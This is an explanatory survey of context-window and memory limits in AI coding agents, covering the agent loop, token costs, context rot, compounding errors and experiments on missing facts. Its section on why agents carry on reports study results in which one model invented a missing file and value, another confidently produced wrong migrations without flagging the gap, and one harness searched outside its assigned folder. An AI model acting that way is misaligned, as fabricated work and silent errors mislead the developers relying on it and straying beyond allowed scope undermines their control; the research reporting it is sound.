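# Context-window and memory limits of AI coding agents, and their remedies

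## How a coding agent works and what fills its context window

An AI coding agent is a program that uses a large language model to do software work. A person describes a task in ordinary language, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and the agent searches the code, edits files and runs tests until it has a result or gives up. Examples include Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex from OpenAI and Pi from Earendil. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and an agent accumulates text quickly as it works. This limit is more noticeable now that agents take on jobs that run for hours. As the space fills, the model uses the text in it less accurately, and the agent can lose facts it found early on and still needs.

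Engineers have tried deleting old material, having a model summarise it, training agents to do the tidying themselves, keeping notes in files, and saving lessons from one task for the next. How well these remedies work depends a good deal on how the agent itself works.

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. For code, Google's *Long context* equates a million tokens with 50,000 lines of 80 characters each, or roughly 20 tokens a line. The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can handle in one call, including both input and output.

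### The agent loop

A language model only takes in text and produces more text, so it can't open a file or run a test. A separate program, the harness, does those things and builds the input for each call to the model. Earendil's *How Compaction Works in Pi* (2026) describes this exchange request by request, and the other agents follow much the same pattern.

Suppose a developer asks an agent to move a payments repository from version 1 to version 2 of a library. The harness sends the model a first request containing standing instructions, a description of the available tools and the developer's message. The model replies with a tool call, which is a short piece of structured text that names a tool and its arguments. This first call might search for every file that imports the library. The harness runs the search, adds the call and its result to the conversation, and sends the whole conversation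 back as a second request. The model then replies with a call to open one of the files, and the harness repeats the process. The loop stops when the model replies without a tool call. The result of a tool call is an observation, one round of call and observation is a step, and the full sequence of reasoning, actions and observations is the trajectory.

The model keeps nothing between calls. Its weights, the numbers learned in training, stay the same while it works, so at step 4 it can use a file it opened at step 3 only because the harness sends step 3 again. Some providers can store the conversation. Google's Interactions API, for instance, keeps it on the server for seven days, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026), so a harness can refer to an earlier exchange by its identifier instead of resending it. The earlier exchange must still be part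 of the model's input to affect the answer.

### What takes up the room

Everything in the request counts toward the window, and so does everything the model generates in reply, as Anthropic's *Context windows* explains. For a coding agent that comes to:

- the system prompt, which holds the agent maker's standing instructions (4,200 tokens in the simulated Claude Code session of Anthropic's *Explore the context window*)
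- the tool definitions, which give each tool's name, purpose and arguments
- instruction files such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, in which a project's developers write down its rules
- the user's messages, including any that arrive halfway through the job
- the model's own reasoning, tool calls and replies
- the observations: file contents, search results, compiler errors, test logs

The system prompt, tools and instruction files are there from the start and hardly grow. User messages are usually short. Nearly all the growth comes from the last two items, mostly from observations.

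Many models write out private reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning uses tokens like any other output. Whether it stays in the context window afterwards depends on the model. Anthropic automatically removes reasoning from earlier turns on older Claude models, but on recent ones it keeps the reasoning by default and bills it as input on each later request.

A model also has no built-in measure of how full its context window is. Among Claude models, only Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 receive a running count of the tokens they have left. For the others, the harness has to track usage from the token count in each response.

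### Window sizes in late 2026, and what happens at the limit

The leading makers all now offer context windows of about a million tokens. Anthropic lists 1 million for Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, and 200,000 for many of its older models. OpenAI's *Compare models* lists 1,050,000 for its two newest, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon share a limit of 1,048,576, and Google Cloud also offers models from Meta and DeepSeek with windows of about a million. Early models could process 8,000 tokens at a time, according to Google. Many coding agents would exceed that limit before the user typed anything.

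Not all of the advertised context window is available for history, because the model's output has to fit in it too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the page for the model that GPT-6.2 Astra replaced, lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which at most 922,000 can be input, leaving 128,000 for output.

If the input alone exceeds the context window, Anthropic's service rejects the whole request with the error "prompt is too long". If the input fits but the answer reaches the limit, recent Claude models stop mid-answer and return a code that gives the reason. In both cases the harness still has the full conversation on disk, so no data is lost, but the agent can't take another step until the input is shortened. Earendil describes the options at that point as starting a new, empty conversation or making a smaller version of the old one. Most harnesses act before the error occurs.

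Anthropic mentions a cruder option for chat products, which is to drop the oldest messages as new ones arrive. This would work poorly for a coding agent, because the oldest message often describes the task.

### The payments migration in numbers

In the payments repository, two early events matter later in the job. At step 5 the user forbids any changes to one folder. At step 12 the agent reads the library's changelog and finds that version 2 measures timeouts in seconds, where version 1 used milliseconds. The agent then works on other parts of the migration and doesn't reach a file that sets a timeout until step 140. If it carries over the old value of 3,000, the new library will wait fifty minutes instead of three seconds.

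Say the fixed part of the prompt takes 15,000 tokens and each step adds 2,500. Of those, 2,100 are observation (about a hundred lines of code) and 400 are reasoning and action, so observations make up 84% of the growth, which is close to what researchers have measured in real trajectories. The user's few short messages are small enough to ignore. After *n* steps the context is

15,000 + 2,500*n* tokens.

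That fills a window of 200,000 tokens after 74 steps and one of 1,000,000 after 394. Each call rereads everything before it, though, so the total the model has read grows much faster than the context does. The first call reads 15,000 tokens, the second 17,500, the third 20,000. Over *n* calls that adds up to

15,000*n* + 2,500 × *n*(*n* − 1)/2 tokens.

| Steps completed | Context at that point | Total input read over all calls |
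|---:|---:|---:|
| 12 | 45,000 | 345,000 |
| 74 | 200,000 | 7.9 million |
| 140 | 365,000 | 26.4 million |
| 394 | 1,000,000 | 199.5 million |

The squared term dominates before long, and a job twice as long costs nearly four times as much reading.

On a model with a 200,000-token window, the harness has to remove or shorten something by step 74, about halfway to the timeout edit. By then, the ban on the folder and the line about seconds are among the oldest things in the history, so any rule that removes old material first will reach them early. With a million-token window, both are still there at step 140, with plenty of room to spare. The changelog entry, however, is now about an eighth of the way into the input, with more than 300,000 tokens of later work after it. A larger window delays the need to remove material, but a model's accuracy still tends to fall as its input grows, an effect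 that engineers call context rot.

### Why caching lowers the price and frees no room

Prompt caching makes it much less expensive to reread 26.4 million tokens to produce 56,000. When a model processes a prompt, the provider can save the intermediate results of that computation. If the next request begins with exactly the same tokens, the provider loads the saved results and computes only the new part. This works well for an agent loop because each request is the previous one with a bit added at the end.

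Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*, lists Astra's input at $8 per million tokens and its cached input at $0.40, a twentieth of the price, and calls this great news for longer agent sessions. Without caching, the input for the 140 calls would cost $211. With caching, about 26.1 million of those tokens cost $0.40 per million and the 362,500 new ones cost $10 per million, OpenAI's rate for writing to the cache, for a total of about $14.

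That is a best case, because it assumes that the cache never expires between calls and that long prompts carry no surcharge. On the older GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI doubles the input and cache rates for any request with more than 272,000 input tokens, a threshold the migration would pass at its 104th call.

The match must also be exact from the first token onward. Earendil points out that if the harness changes something early in the history, the provider has to recompute everything after the change, even where the later text is identical. So shortening old history loses some of the cache's savings each time, and a harness that trims a little at every step may save less money than you would expect from its token count.

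Cached tokens still occupy the context window, as Anthropic states, and the model still has to find the line about seconds among 365,000 tokens. Caching removes much of the financial reason to keep the context short, but the other reasons remain.

### Three things called memory

People use "memory" to mean at least three different things in a coding agent, and mixing them up causes a lot of confusion.

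One is what the model learned in training, which covers programming languages, popular libraries and common coding habits up to a cutoff date. For GPT-6.2 Astra, that date is May 18, 2026. If version 2 of the payments library came out later, the model has learned only that timeouts are in milliseconds. Its training then strongly favors the wrong answer, and only text in its context window can correct that.

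The second kind is the text in the context window. Anthropic calls this a "working memory" and Google compares it to short-term memory. Like human short-term memory, the window has limited capacity, but its contents don't fade by themselves. Each token stays unchanged until the harness removes it.

The third kind is an external store, meaning anything outside the window that the agent can write to and read back. It may be the repository itself, a notes file, a database or a commercial service such as Google's Memory Bank, which extracts facts from an agent's conversations and keeps them for later ones. An external store can be any size and persists after the session ends, but its contents don't affect the model until the harness or a tool call copies them into the window. At step 140 the changelog is very probably still on disk where the agent found it, but the agent would have to open it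 again and would need a reason to do so.

### SWE-bench, the usual test

Much of the evidence on this subject comes from SWE-bench, a benchmark that Carlos Jimenez, John Yang and colleagues released in 2023. It contains 2,294 real problems from twelve open-source Python projects, each an issue that a user reported and a developer later fixed. The agent gets the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix. It never sees the tests that decide the result. Some of these tests failed before the developer's fix and passed after it, and the others passed both before and after. An agent's resolve rate is the share of problems for which all these tests pass after its changes.

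Some of the original SWE-bench problems were too vague to solve, and some had tests that rejected valid solutions. In 2024 OpenAI had software developers screen a sample of the problems to produce SWE-bench Verified, a 500-problem subset. Researchers studying agent memory have used it heavily because it is cheap to run and its scores are widely known.

In February 2026 OpenAI said that SWE-bench Verified had lost its value, because models had seen some of the problems in training and many of the tests it audited still rejected correct solutions, according to *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026) by the research group Epoch AI. A high score is therefore weaker evidence of a model's skill than it seems. Comparing the same model on the same problems with and without a memory technique is more reliable, since both runs benefit from what the model saw in training. That exposure may still distort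 the comparison, because a model that half remembers a fix depends less on what is in its context window, so losing part of the window would hurt its performance less than if it had never seen the fix.

The other weakness of Verified is that its problems are short. The developers who screened them judged that about nine in ten would take an experienced engineer less than an hour. Few resemble a migration in which step 140 depends on step 12, so a technique that does no harm on Verified could still do harm on the longer jobs people want it for.

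## Why the usable context is smaller than the window

With a million-token window, the changelog is still in the model's input at step 140 of the payments migration. Whether the model writes the timeout in seconds depends on how well it works with 365,000 tokens of text, which the window size doesn't measure. A developer needs to know the usable context, the longest input at which the model still does a particular job reliably.

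A model's usable context for a given task is the largest length *L* such that the model succeeds at least a required fraction *p* of the time at every length up to *L*. It therefore depends on both the task and *p*. A model may quote a sentence from anywhere in a million-token prompt and still fail to repair a bug in a prompt of 128,000 tokens. Someone who needs nine in ten edits to be correct can also use less context than someone who accepts seven in ten and catches the errors in review.

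### Three causes of the same wrong number

Suppose the agent writes 3,000 at step 140. The developer sees only a wrong number in a diff, which could have at least three different causes.

One possible cause is overflow. The harness cleared the changelog at step 74 to make room, so the line about seconds was not in the input. Another is context rot, where the line was in the input but the model failed to use it among all the other text, or fell back on a pattern from its training. A third is compounding error, where the mistake may have happened much earlier. For example, the agent may have written a helper function at step 60 that expects milliseconds and passes the value straight to the new library. At step 140 it read the helper, followed it and got the wrong result. Compounding error depends on how many steps build on one another, even when the text is short.

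A developer with the logs can usually tell these causes apart. If the changelog line is missing from the request that produced the edit, the cause is overflow. If the line is there, the developer can give the same model only that line and the file. A correct answer then suggests that the length of the original input caused the error, while the same wrong answer suggests that the cause is something the agent built earlier or a lack of skill. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) uses finer categories, separating information that was unavailable, not retrieved, poorly placed in the prompt, insufficient, or present but not used by the model.

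Logs are less useful for deciding which cause matters most overall, because steps and tokens rise together in a normal session. A chart of failures against token count therefore looks just like one against steps. Separating the two effects requires an experiment that varies one while holding the other constant.

### The case for a longer window

The most direct remedy would be to keep the history intact and give the model a window big enough to hold it. Much of the work that went into fitting text into the 8,000-token windows of early models is no longer needed.

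In March 2026, Anthropic opened million-token windows on two models with no surcharge for long prompts. It wrote in *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6* that the "engineering work, lossy summarization, and context clearing" of earlier long-context work were no longer needed. (Lossy summarization discards detail.) Most of the customers it quotes had trouble because their work overflowed the context window. One described an agent that used more than 100,000 tokens searching logs, databases and source code, after which compaction removed details and the debugging kept repeating itself. The makers of Devin, a coding agent, found that large diffs didn't fit in 200,000 tokens, so their review agent read them in pieces and lost track of the dependencies between files. Another customer raised its agent's window from 200,000 to 500,000 tokens, and the agent used fewer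 tokens in total, perhaps because it no longer had to look things up twice.

OpenAI supplied stronger evidence in September, when it released GPT-6 Astra. In the MRCR test, a model reads a very long conversation containing several nearly identical requests, such as requests for a poem on the same subject, and must reproduce the answer to a particular one. The wrong answers look much like the right one, so the model can't succeed by spotting an odd sentence. With eight such requests, OpenAI reports that Astra scored 100% on inputs of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3% on inputs of 512,000 to a million. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 91.5% and 73.8% on the same ranges. Willison commented that OpenAI "may have vanquished" one of the field's ongoing challenges.

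A longer window solves the problem only if the work fits in it, the model uses everything in it, and reading it all is affordable.

### Does the work fit?

Coding tasks very often fit in the context window. The 140-step migration takes up a little over a third of a million-token window, and most SWE-bench problems need far less.

Jarmak's review draws on results from repositories of millions to tens of millions of lines. At 20 tokens a line, ten million lines come to 200 million tokens, enough to fill the window two hundred times. An agent searches a repository and opens only some of its files, so the length of the job usually matters more than the size of the code. But jobs are getting longer, and an agent that works overnight can take more than the 394 steps at which the migration would fill its window.

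One customer in Anthropic's announcement saw 15% fewer compactions after moving to the million-token window, so roughly 85% of them still happened. That company handles large PDFs, datasets and images, and a coding team might see a bigger change. The OpenAI page that reports Astra's near-perfect scores also announces a new way for Codex to keep notes across several context windows, so OpenAI evidently expects users to fill a window of more than a million tokens.

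A longer window delays overflow, and many tasks finish before it fills. This benefit is the best-supported part of the argument for longer windows.

### Does the model use what is in the window?

Researchers have doubted since at least 2023 that models can make full use of their context windows. That year, in "Lost in the Middle", Nelson Liu and colleagues gave models a question and a stack of documents, only one of which held the answer, and varied that document's position. The models did worst when it was in the middle. In 2025 the database company Chroma published "Context Rot", which helped popularize the term and reported that answer quality fell consistently as the input grew.

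Grabowski (2026), in *The Spec Growth Engine*, cites both as reasons to give coding agents less text and choose it better. He distinguishes them from a rule of thumb among users of these agents, who grow cautious once a window is about 40% full and call the region beyond it the "Dumb Zone". Grabowski notes that nobody has proved a threshold at 40% and that the actual threshold depends on the model and the task.

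In its current documentation, which covers models it released in November 2026, Anthropic still warns that accuracy and recall degrade as the token count grows. It says that choosing what goes into the context matters as much as having room for it, and that compaction is the primary strategy for long conversations. Eight months earlier, it had announced that lossy summarising was unnecessary. That announcement was partly a sales pitch, but even its own figures were consistent with the later warning. Opus 4.6 scored 78.3% on MRCR at a million tokens, which Anthropic described as the best of any leading model at that length.

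#### Fixing bugs in longer and longer prompts

The usual citation for code is *LongCodeBench* (Rando, Kyuragi and colleagues, 2025), in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet's success rate at fixing bugs fell from 29% to 3% as prompts grew longer. *LongCodeBench* uses 600 real bugs from 61 public Python projects, 100 for each of six prompt lengths. Every prompt contained the bug description, the files changed by the developers' own fix, and enough randomly chosen files from the same project to reach the target length. The model had to write a patch in a single call, without tools, and succeeded only if all the relevant tests passed.

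The same researchers also wrote 443 multiple-choice questions about how particular codebases behave, and put the whole repository in the prompt with each one. They discarded any question that a model could answer without seeing the code.

| Prompt length | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, bugs fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, bugs fixed | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, questions | Gemini 2.5 Pro, questions |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
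| 32K | 29% | 23% | 65.5% | 75.2% |
| 64K | 19% | 25% | 69.7% | 71.1% |
| 128K | 15% | 22% | 71.7% | 71.7% |
| 256K | 3% | 24% | 66.6% | 67.7% |
| 512K | – | 12% | – | 68.1% |
| 1M | – | 7% | – | 69.8% |

If usable context means the longest context at which a model still fixes one bug in five, Claude's was 32,000 tokens and Gemini's was 256,000. Both models answered at least 65% of the multiple-choice questions correctly at every context length they accepted. A question with four options may need only one or two facts from the repository, and guessing gets a quarter of them right. A patch has to be correct in every line, so a small loss of accuracy can make it fail.

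The 3% that Grabowski cites as evidence of context rot may be at least partly due to overflow, because many of the prompts may not have fitted in the window. Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a window of 200,000 tokens, although Rando and colleagues list it as 256,000. The bug prompts at the 256,000-token length averaged 62 files of about 4,200 tokens each, or roughly 260,000 tokens in total. (The code questions labelled 256K averaged only about 170,000 tokens, so most of those would have fitted.) The fall from 29% to 15% between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens is safer evidence, since those prompts were well inside the window and, with 100 bugs at each length, chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large.

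Another possible explanation is that the longer prompts contained harder bugs. The repository counts for the six lengths add up to 61, the total for the whole test, which suggests that no project appears at two lengths, so each length probably tested different bugs. Gemini did as well on the bugs in prompts of up to 256,000 tokens as on those in the shortest prompts, which is evidence against this explanation up to that length. Its scores fell to 12% and 7% on the two longest prompts, so its results can't rule out harder bugs there.

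A model can also do poorly on a task whatever the context length. GPT-4.1 fixed only 1% or 2% of the bugs at every length, including the shortest, though it answered 80% of the questions at a million tokens.

#### What the newer models change

All of these models are well over a year old. On MRCR, the newer GPT-6 Astra can use nearly all of its context window. OpenAI's table also lists Claude and Gemini models but gives no MRCR scores for them, so it doesn't show whether other makers' models have improved as much.

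MRCR, however, specifies exactly what the model must find. GraphWalks, another long-context test, is more demanding. Its prompt is a long list of links between points in a network. In the easier version, the model must name every point that links directly to a given one. In the harder version, called breadth-first search (BFS), the model starts at one point and follows the links outward for several steps, so each lookup depends on the one before. The F1 score penalises both missing and wrong answers, and 100 is perfect.

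Agentpedia, a secondary source, summarises Anthropic's own test results for Claude Mythos 5, from June 2026. On the search version, Mythos 5 scored 91.1 at 256,000 tokens and 79.4 at a million, while the older Opus 4.8 fell from 85.9 to 68.1. On the version that needs only direct links, Mythos 5 scored 97.5 at a million tokens. So in mid-2026 a leading model could find almost any single item in a full window, but scored 18 points lower when it had to find one item to know what to look for next. Following a call from function to function through a codebase is closer to the search version.

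The long-context section of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a September release, lists only one test, ProgramBench, and no longer includes GraphWalks.

Unlike in both tests, nobody asks the model about the earlier text when it makes an edit. At step 140, the prompt doesn't include a question about which unit version 2 uses, so the model has to recognise that the unit matters before it can look for it. Distance alone may be a minor obstacle by comparison, since a supplied fact worked at every distance tested in an experiment covered in the next section.

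### Can you afford to read it all?

Cost used to be a strong objection to long prompts, but falling prices have weakened it a great deal. Anthropic now charges the same rate per token for a 900,000-token request to Opus 4.6 as for a 9,000-token one. The same holds for its other million-token models except Haiku 5.5, which costs more for prompts over 100,000 tokens. Prices have also fallen for cached tokens, which are text the model has already processed. Anthropic cut its price for them by 75% in September 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), while the base price of new Fable 5.1 input stayed at $10 per million tokens. OpenAI charged $1 per million cached tokens on GPT-6 Astra and charges 40 cents on its successor.

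If the migration continued until the window was full, the input for all 394 calls would cost about $1,600 at GPT-6.2 Astra's rates without caching. With perfect caching, it would cost about $89, including $79 for rereading. Many companies pay that much for an hour or two of an engineer's time, so a single long session is affordable if it does useful work.

The full-window job still costs more than six times as much as the 140-step one, for 2.8 times as many steps. A company that runs thousands of sessions a day may keep them short for that reason alone, even if the model would work just as well with everything left in the context.

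### Errors that grow with the number of steps

So far the trouble has come from the amount of text. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, argues that the number of steps does more of the damage. If an agent gets each step right with probability *r*, and nothing corrects its mistakes, it completes *H* dependent steps with probability

*r*^*H*.

Small error rates compound over many steps, regardless of how much text is in the window. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 140 such steps without a mistake only 24% of the time. At 99.9% accuracy per step, it does so 87% of the time. To reach 90%, it must make no more than about one error in 1,300 steps.

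Mittal tested the idea on nine models, ranging from a 1.2-billion-parameter open model to DeepSeek-V3 and including GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The tasks were small synthetic puzzles, and none involved code, although the paper's subtitle refers to production decision-making. In one, the agent kept several account balances up to date. In another, it tracked a variable's value through a series of assignments with distracting text in between. In a third, it applied a sequence of edits to a short string. The fourth was the most like real agent work, because the agent had to follow a chain of hidden links by calling a tool that revealed only the next link each time.

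On the link-following task, seven of the nine models succeeded every time when the chain had two links, but the best score at sixteen links was 33%. Qwen2.5-72B scored 100% at four links, 87% at eight and 13% at sixteen. Sixteen short lookups fill only a small part of these models' windows, so overflow can't explain the drop, and a crowded context seems an unlikely cause.

For the other three tasks, Mittal gave the models the same problems under three conditions, with 2 to 32 operations in each problem.

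| Condition | How the operations arrived | What the model could see | Change in log-odds of success per doubling of steps |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Natural | one per turn | the full history | −0.44 |
| Compressed | one per turn | a carried-over state and recent history | −0.69 |
| Padded | all in one turn | every operation at once | −0.40 |

The last column is easier to read as odds. Each doubling of the number of steps multiplied the odds of success by about 0.64 with the full history and halved them with the shortened history. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time at 2 steps would, after four doublings to 32 steps, succeed about 61% of the time with the full history and 36% with the shortened one. The difference between the natural and padded slopes was small enough to be chance.

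Mittal concludes that the decline comes from the number of steps and not from context length, since a shorter context should have helped if length were the cause. The padded result supports part of this. Success fell at nearly the same rate when all the operations came in one message, so spreading them over many turns isn't the cause, which leaves the chain of operations itself.

The compressed result is harder to interpret because the model had less text to read but had also lost some of its own earlier work. If the carried-over state omitted or misstated a balance, the error would affect every later step. The steeper decline therefore shows that losing history can hurt performance, but not that extra text is harmless. Testing that would require adding irrelevant text while keeping all the useful history and the same number of steps. None of the three conditions did this, including the padded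 condition, which contained no filler despite its name.

The paper has other weaknesses. The models were small or old by late 2026, and results from 32 short operations are weak evidence of how a model handles a context of 300,000 tokens. Some of the headline projections also don't follow from the formula. Mittal reports a mean per-step reliability of 0.61 and projects a 42% success rate over eight steps, but 0.61 to the eighth power is about 2%. Averaging each model's separate curve might give a figure like 42%, because the strongest models would raise the average, but that figure wouldn't describe any particular agent.

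Accuracy per step also fell, from an average of 58% in the first third of the long trajectories to 44% in the last third. Mittal's explanation is that an agent rarely recovers from its first mistake, so later steps start from bad information. A growing context could also cause this drop, and these data don't rule that out.

In LongCodeBench, Rando and colleagues gave each model a single call, so there were no earlier steps to go wrong, yet Claude's success rate halved between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. Mittal's link-following agents failed after a handful of short calls. Context rot and compounding error can therefore occur separately. A long coding session has both a long context and many steps, and Mittal's evidence isn't strong enough to show which problem does more harm there.

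A test with real coding agents found a pattern similar to Mittal's. Qi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *WITNESSGYM*, planted bugs in six Java projects, told agents the kind of bug and its location, and asked them to write a test that would expose it. To study the effect of length, they grouped 400 cases of one kind of bug, an inverted condition, by how many different functions ran in the original test that exposed it. Codex with GPT-5.4 succeeded in 80% of cases with up to 40 functions and 52% of cases with 121 to 150. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 dropped by 36 percentage points.

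Qi and colleagues call this number the length of the "execution context", but it counts functions, not tokens, so the drop isn't a direct measure of context rot. To expose a bug behind 130 functions, an agent has to set up the right objects, make calls in the right order and work out what state the program will be in at each point. Agents still struggled to do this when told which functions were involved. Across a broader sample of 900 cases, that information raised their success rates by only 2 to 5 points.

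Unlike the agents in Mittal's puzzles, coding agents can check their work as they go. A compiler error or a failed test can reveal a mistake at step 60 before eighty more steps depend on it, and Mittal recommends checks of this kind. When an agent can catch and repair most of its errors, *r*^*H* underestimates its chance of success. The tests would probably miss the wrong timeout, though, because the value only matters when a payment service stops responding, and few test suites include a fifty-minute wait.

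## Which facts an agent needs at the moment it edits

By step 140 of the payments migration, the agent has about 365,000 tokens of history, but it needs only a few facts to set the timeout correctly. Operating systems faced a similar problem in the 1960s, when programs became too large for their computers' main memory. In *The Working Set Model for Program Behavior* (1968), Peter Denning defined a program's working set as the smallest collection of information that must be in main memory for the program to run efficiently.

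The operating system divides a program into equal-sized pages. It can't determine in advance which pages the program will need, so Denning's method keeps those used in the last few moments, on the assumption that the program will soon use them again. When the program refers to a page that isn't in memory, which is called a page fault, the system detects this from a table of page locations and pauses the program until it has fetched the page. A wrong prediction therefore delays the program but never makes its answer wrong.

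*The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (Mohammadi, Klein et al., 2026) applies the idea to coding agents, defining the working set as the facts that must be available to the model when it makes a given edit. The analogy fails in an important way because facts in a repository have no address. The rule that version 2 counts timeouts in seconds might be in a changelog, a test or a comment, and nothing in the timeout file points to any of them. Stale facts aren't marked either, so an old README that still gives the unit as milliseconds looks as current as the changelog. Recent use is also a poor guide to which facts the agent needs, since the agent read the changelog 128 steps before it needed it.

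The nearest equivalent to a page fault is a model requesting something the harness removed. *The Missing Memory Hierarchy* (Mason, 2026) describes Pichay, a program that replaces old file contents with a short marker that names the file and suggests rereading it if necessary. In a replay of recorded sessions with 1.4 million simulated removals, models requested the removed text again only 0.0254% of the time. Because the removals were simulated, the models still had the text and little reason to request it, so the low rate is not reassuring. Even in live use, Pichay cannot count a fault when a model needs a file but doesn't realise it, as when an agent writes 3,000 without reopening the changelog.

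### Counting the missing facts

Mohammadi and colleagues call the shortfall coherence debt. For an edit *e*, it is the number of required facts that neither the context nor the model's training supplies:

*D*(*e*) = | *C*(*e*) \ (*R* ∪ *K*) |

*C*(*e*) is the set of facts the edit requires, *R* is the set in context when the agent writes, and *K* is the set the model knows from training. The formula counts the facts in *C*(*e*) that are in neither *R* nor *K*. This assumes that a fact is equally useful whether it comes from context or from training.

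The agent needs about four facts to make the timeout edit. Suppose version 2 of the library is newer than the model's training data, and the harness has cleared all the early history from its 200,000-token window.

| Required fact | Source | Available, 200,000-token window | Available, million-token window |
|---|---|---|---|
| The current value is 3,000 | the file the agent just opened | yes | yes |
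| Version 1 used milliseconds | training | yes | yes |
| Version 2 uses seconds | changelog, step 12 | no | yes |
| One folder is off limits | user's message, step 5 | no | yes |
| **Coherence debt** | | **2** | **0** |

If the harness clears only tool results and keeps the user's messages, the debt is 1, which is still enough to cause the fifty-minute wait. Reopening the changelog reduces the debt to 0.

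Zero debt doesn't guarantee a correct edit, because the model can still overlook a fact in its context. The required facts also depend on how the agent makes the change, so two correct patches can require different facts.

### Facts from the prompt and facts from training

To test the formula, Mohammadi and colleagues invented four libraries, one each in Rust, Go, Python and JavaScript, and wrote a migration from version 1 to version 2 for each. In the Python library, for instance, `strict = True` became `mode = 'strict'`. Each migration had three files to edit, a changelog and twelve requirements that a program could check.

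The models first got only a description of the task, with no files or tools. In 154 trials, no model met a single requirement. The researchers then put the changelog and the original source files in the prompt. Of 300 trials, 299 met at least 9 of the 12 requirements, and 213 met all 12. In the remaining trial, the model wrote prose instead of files.

The first result is unsurprising, since a model can't guess names that somebody has just made up, and Mohammadi and colleagues treat the pair as calibration. Their test with a real library is more informative. They used Pydantic, a popular Python library for checking data, whose migration from version 1 to version 2 was very probably in the models' training data. Working without files, the models passed the same 53 of 79 tests in 32 of 36 trials. The researchers then renamed everything in the library so that the models' knowledge of it no longer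 helped. Across seven families of models, 66 of 70 trials ended with the same 24 tests passing. Those tests covered ordinary application code. The others depended on the renamed features, and models from different makers failed them because they lacked the same facts.

A smaller experiment suggests that the two sources don't always combine as neatly as the formula implies. In 52 trials, Mohammadi and colleagues renamed 5, 10 or 19 of Pydantic's symbols and recorded whether models used the new names they were given. The models used only the new name for 30% of the symbols when five had changed, and for 18% when ten or nineteen had. They often went back to the old name or mixed the two in one file. What a model learned in training can thus interfere with its use of information in its context, which is also a risk for the timeout edit.

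### What a missing fact costs

The researchers also measured the damage from each missing fact. They built tasks from eight independent groups of three Python files. Each group depended on one secret number, stored in a single place, and had four tests to check the result, 32 in all. The researchers then varied how many groups were missing their number and ran six trials at each level.

| Numbers withheld | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
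|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Median tests passed, of 32 | 32 | 24 | 16 | 8 | 0 |

When a number was missing, the four tests that depended on it failed and no others did. This happened whether the researchers deleted the file that held the number or left a file of the same length without it. Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that failures from missing facts add up but don't cause further failures. The design makes that outcome likely, though, because the groups shared nothing, so an error in one couldn't affect another. In a real repository, many edits may depend on one fact, so one missing fact can cause errors that compound.

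An agent might try to make up for a missing fact by doing more work, and agents vary widely in how much they read. In 144 trials of six combinations of model and harness, every trial passed every test, but total input ranged 12.8-fold, from 293,882 to 3,752,134 tokens. Peak context-window use varied only 1.8-fold. The setup with the least input made five tool calls, and the one with the most made 79, resending the conversation each time.

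Some of that spread comes from the tasks, which were of three different sizes. In a follow-up that gives a fairer comparison, Claude Haiku read 5.7 million tokens to finish work that Claude Opus finished with 459,000. Both ran in Claude Code, so the gap came from the model, not the harness. Most of these tokens came from the cache, so token counts are a poor guide to cost. Reading more did essentially nothing to make up for missing facts. When the researchers withheld half the facts, all five setups in the follow-up fell to between 50% and 53%, and when they withheld every fact, all five fell to zero.

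### Why the agent carries on

A coding agent has no equivalent of a page fault, which stops a program when data it needs isn't in memory. The harness has no list of the facts an edit requires, so it can't detect that one is missing. Unless the model notices the gap and mentions it, the agent makes the edit without that fact.

Mohammadi and colleagues deleted every required fact from a task and recorded how often each agent said it was blocked.

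| Model and harness | Trials in which the agent said it was blocked |
|---|---:|
| Claude Opus, Claude Code | 8 of 8 |
| Claude Fable, Claude Code | 6 of 8 |
| Claude Sonnet, Claude Code | 2 of 8 |
| Claude Haiku, Claude Code | 1 of 8 |
| GPT-5, Codex | 0 of 8 |
| GLM-5.2, opencode | 0 of 6 |

In three trials Haiku created the missing file and made up a value for it. Codex confidently produced a wrong migration every time. The groups are small, but the four Claude models shared a harness, so the choice of model matters a great deal. The opencode result deserves less weight because the researchers had to drop that harness from a related test when it searched outside its assigned folder.

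*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on gaps that are harder to notice than a missing file. For 150 software tasks, the researchers removed or obscured several pieces of information that an agent could discover it needed only after starting work, and gave it a tool for asking a person. With full information, four leading models from early 2026 solved 67% to 85% of the tasks in at least one of three attempts. When they had to notice the gaps and ask, they solved 1% to 9%. The scoring is strict, since an agent that resolves three of four gaps still fails, but no model resolved more than 36% of the gaps. The researchers also trained a smaller model to ask better questions, and it then solved more tasks, so training can probably reduce the problem.

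The timeout may be even harder, because the file already contains a plausible value, the model has learned a unit that fits it, and nothing looks incomplete.

### Why a log of what the agent read can't show the gap

A harness usually records which files the agent opened, and a developer might expect to find missing facts by checking that record. Mohammadi and colleagues tried this by scoring each edit on the share of closely related files that the agent had read in its last few tool calls. They counted two files as related if one imported the other.

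The score counts some facts as missing even though the agent has them, because a log of reads doesn't record facts that the model learned in training or received in the prompt. The researchers simulated every combination of read, remembered and missing facts for edits requiring two to six facts. The agent had every fact it needed in 124 of the simulated runs, but the log-based method still reported missing facts in 119 of them.

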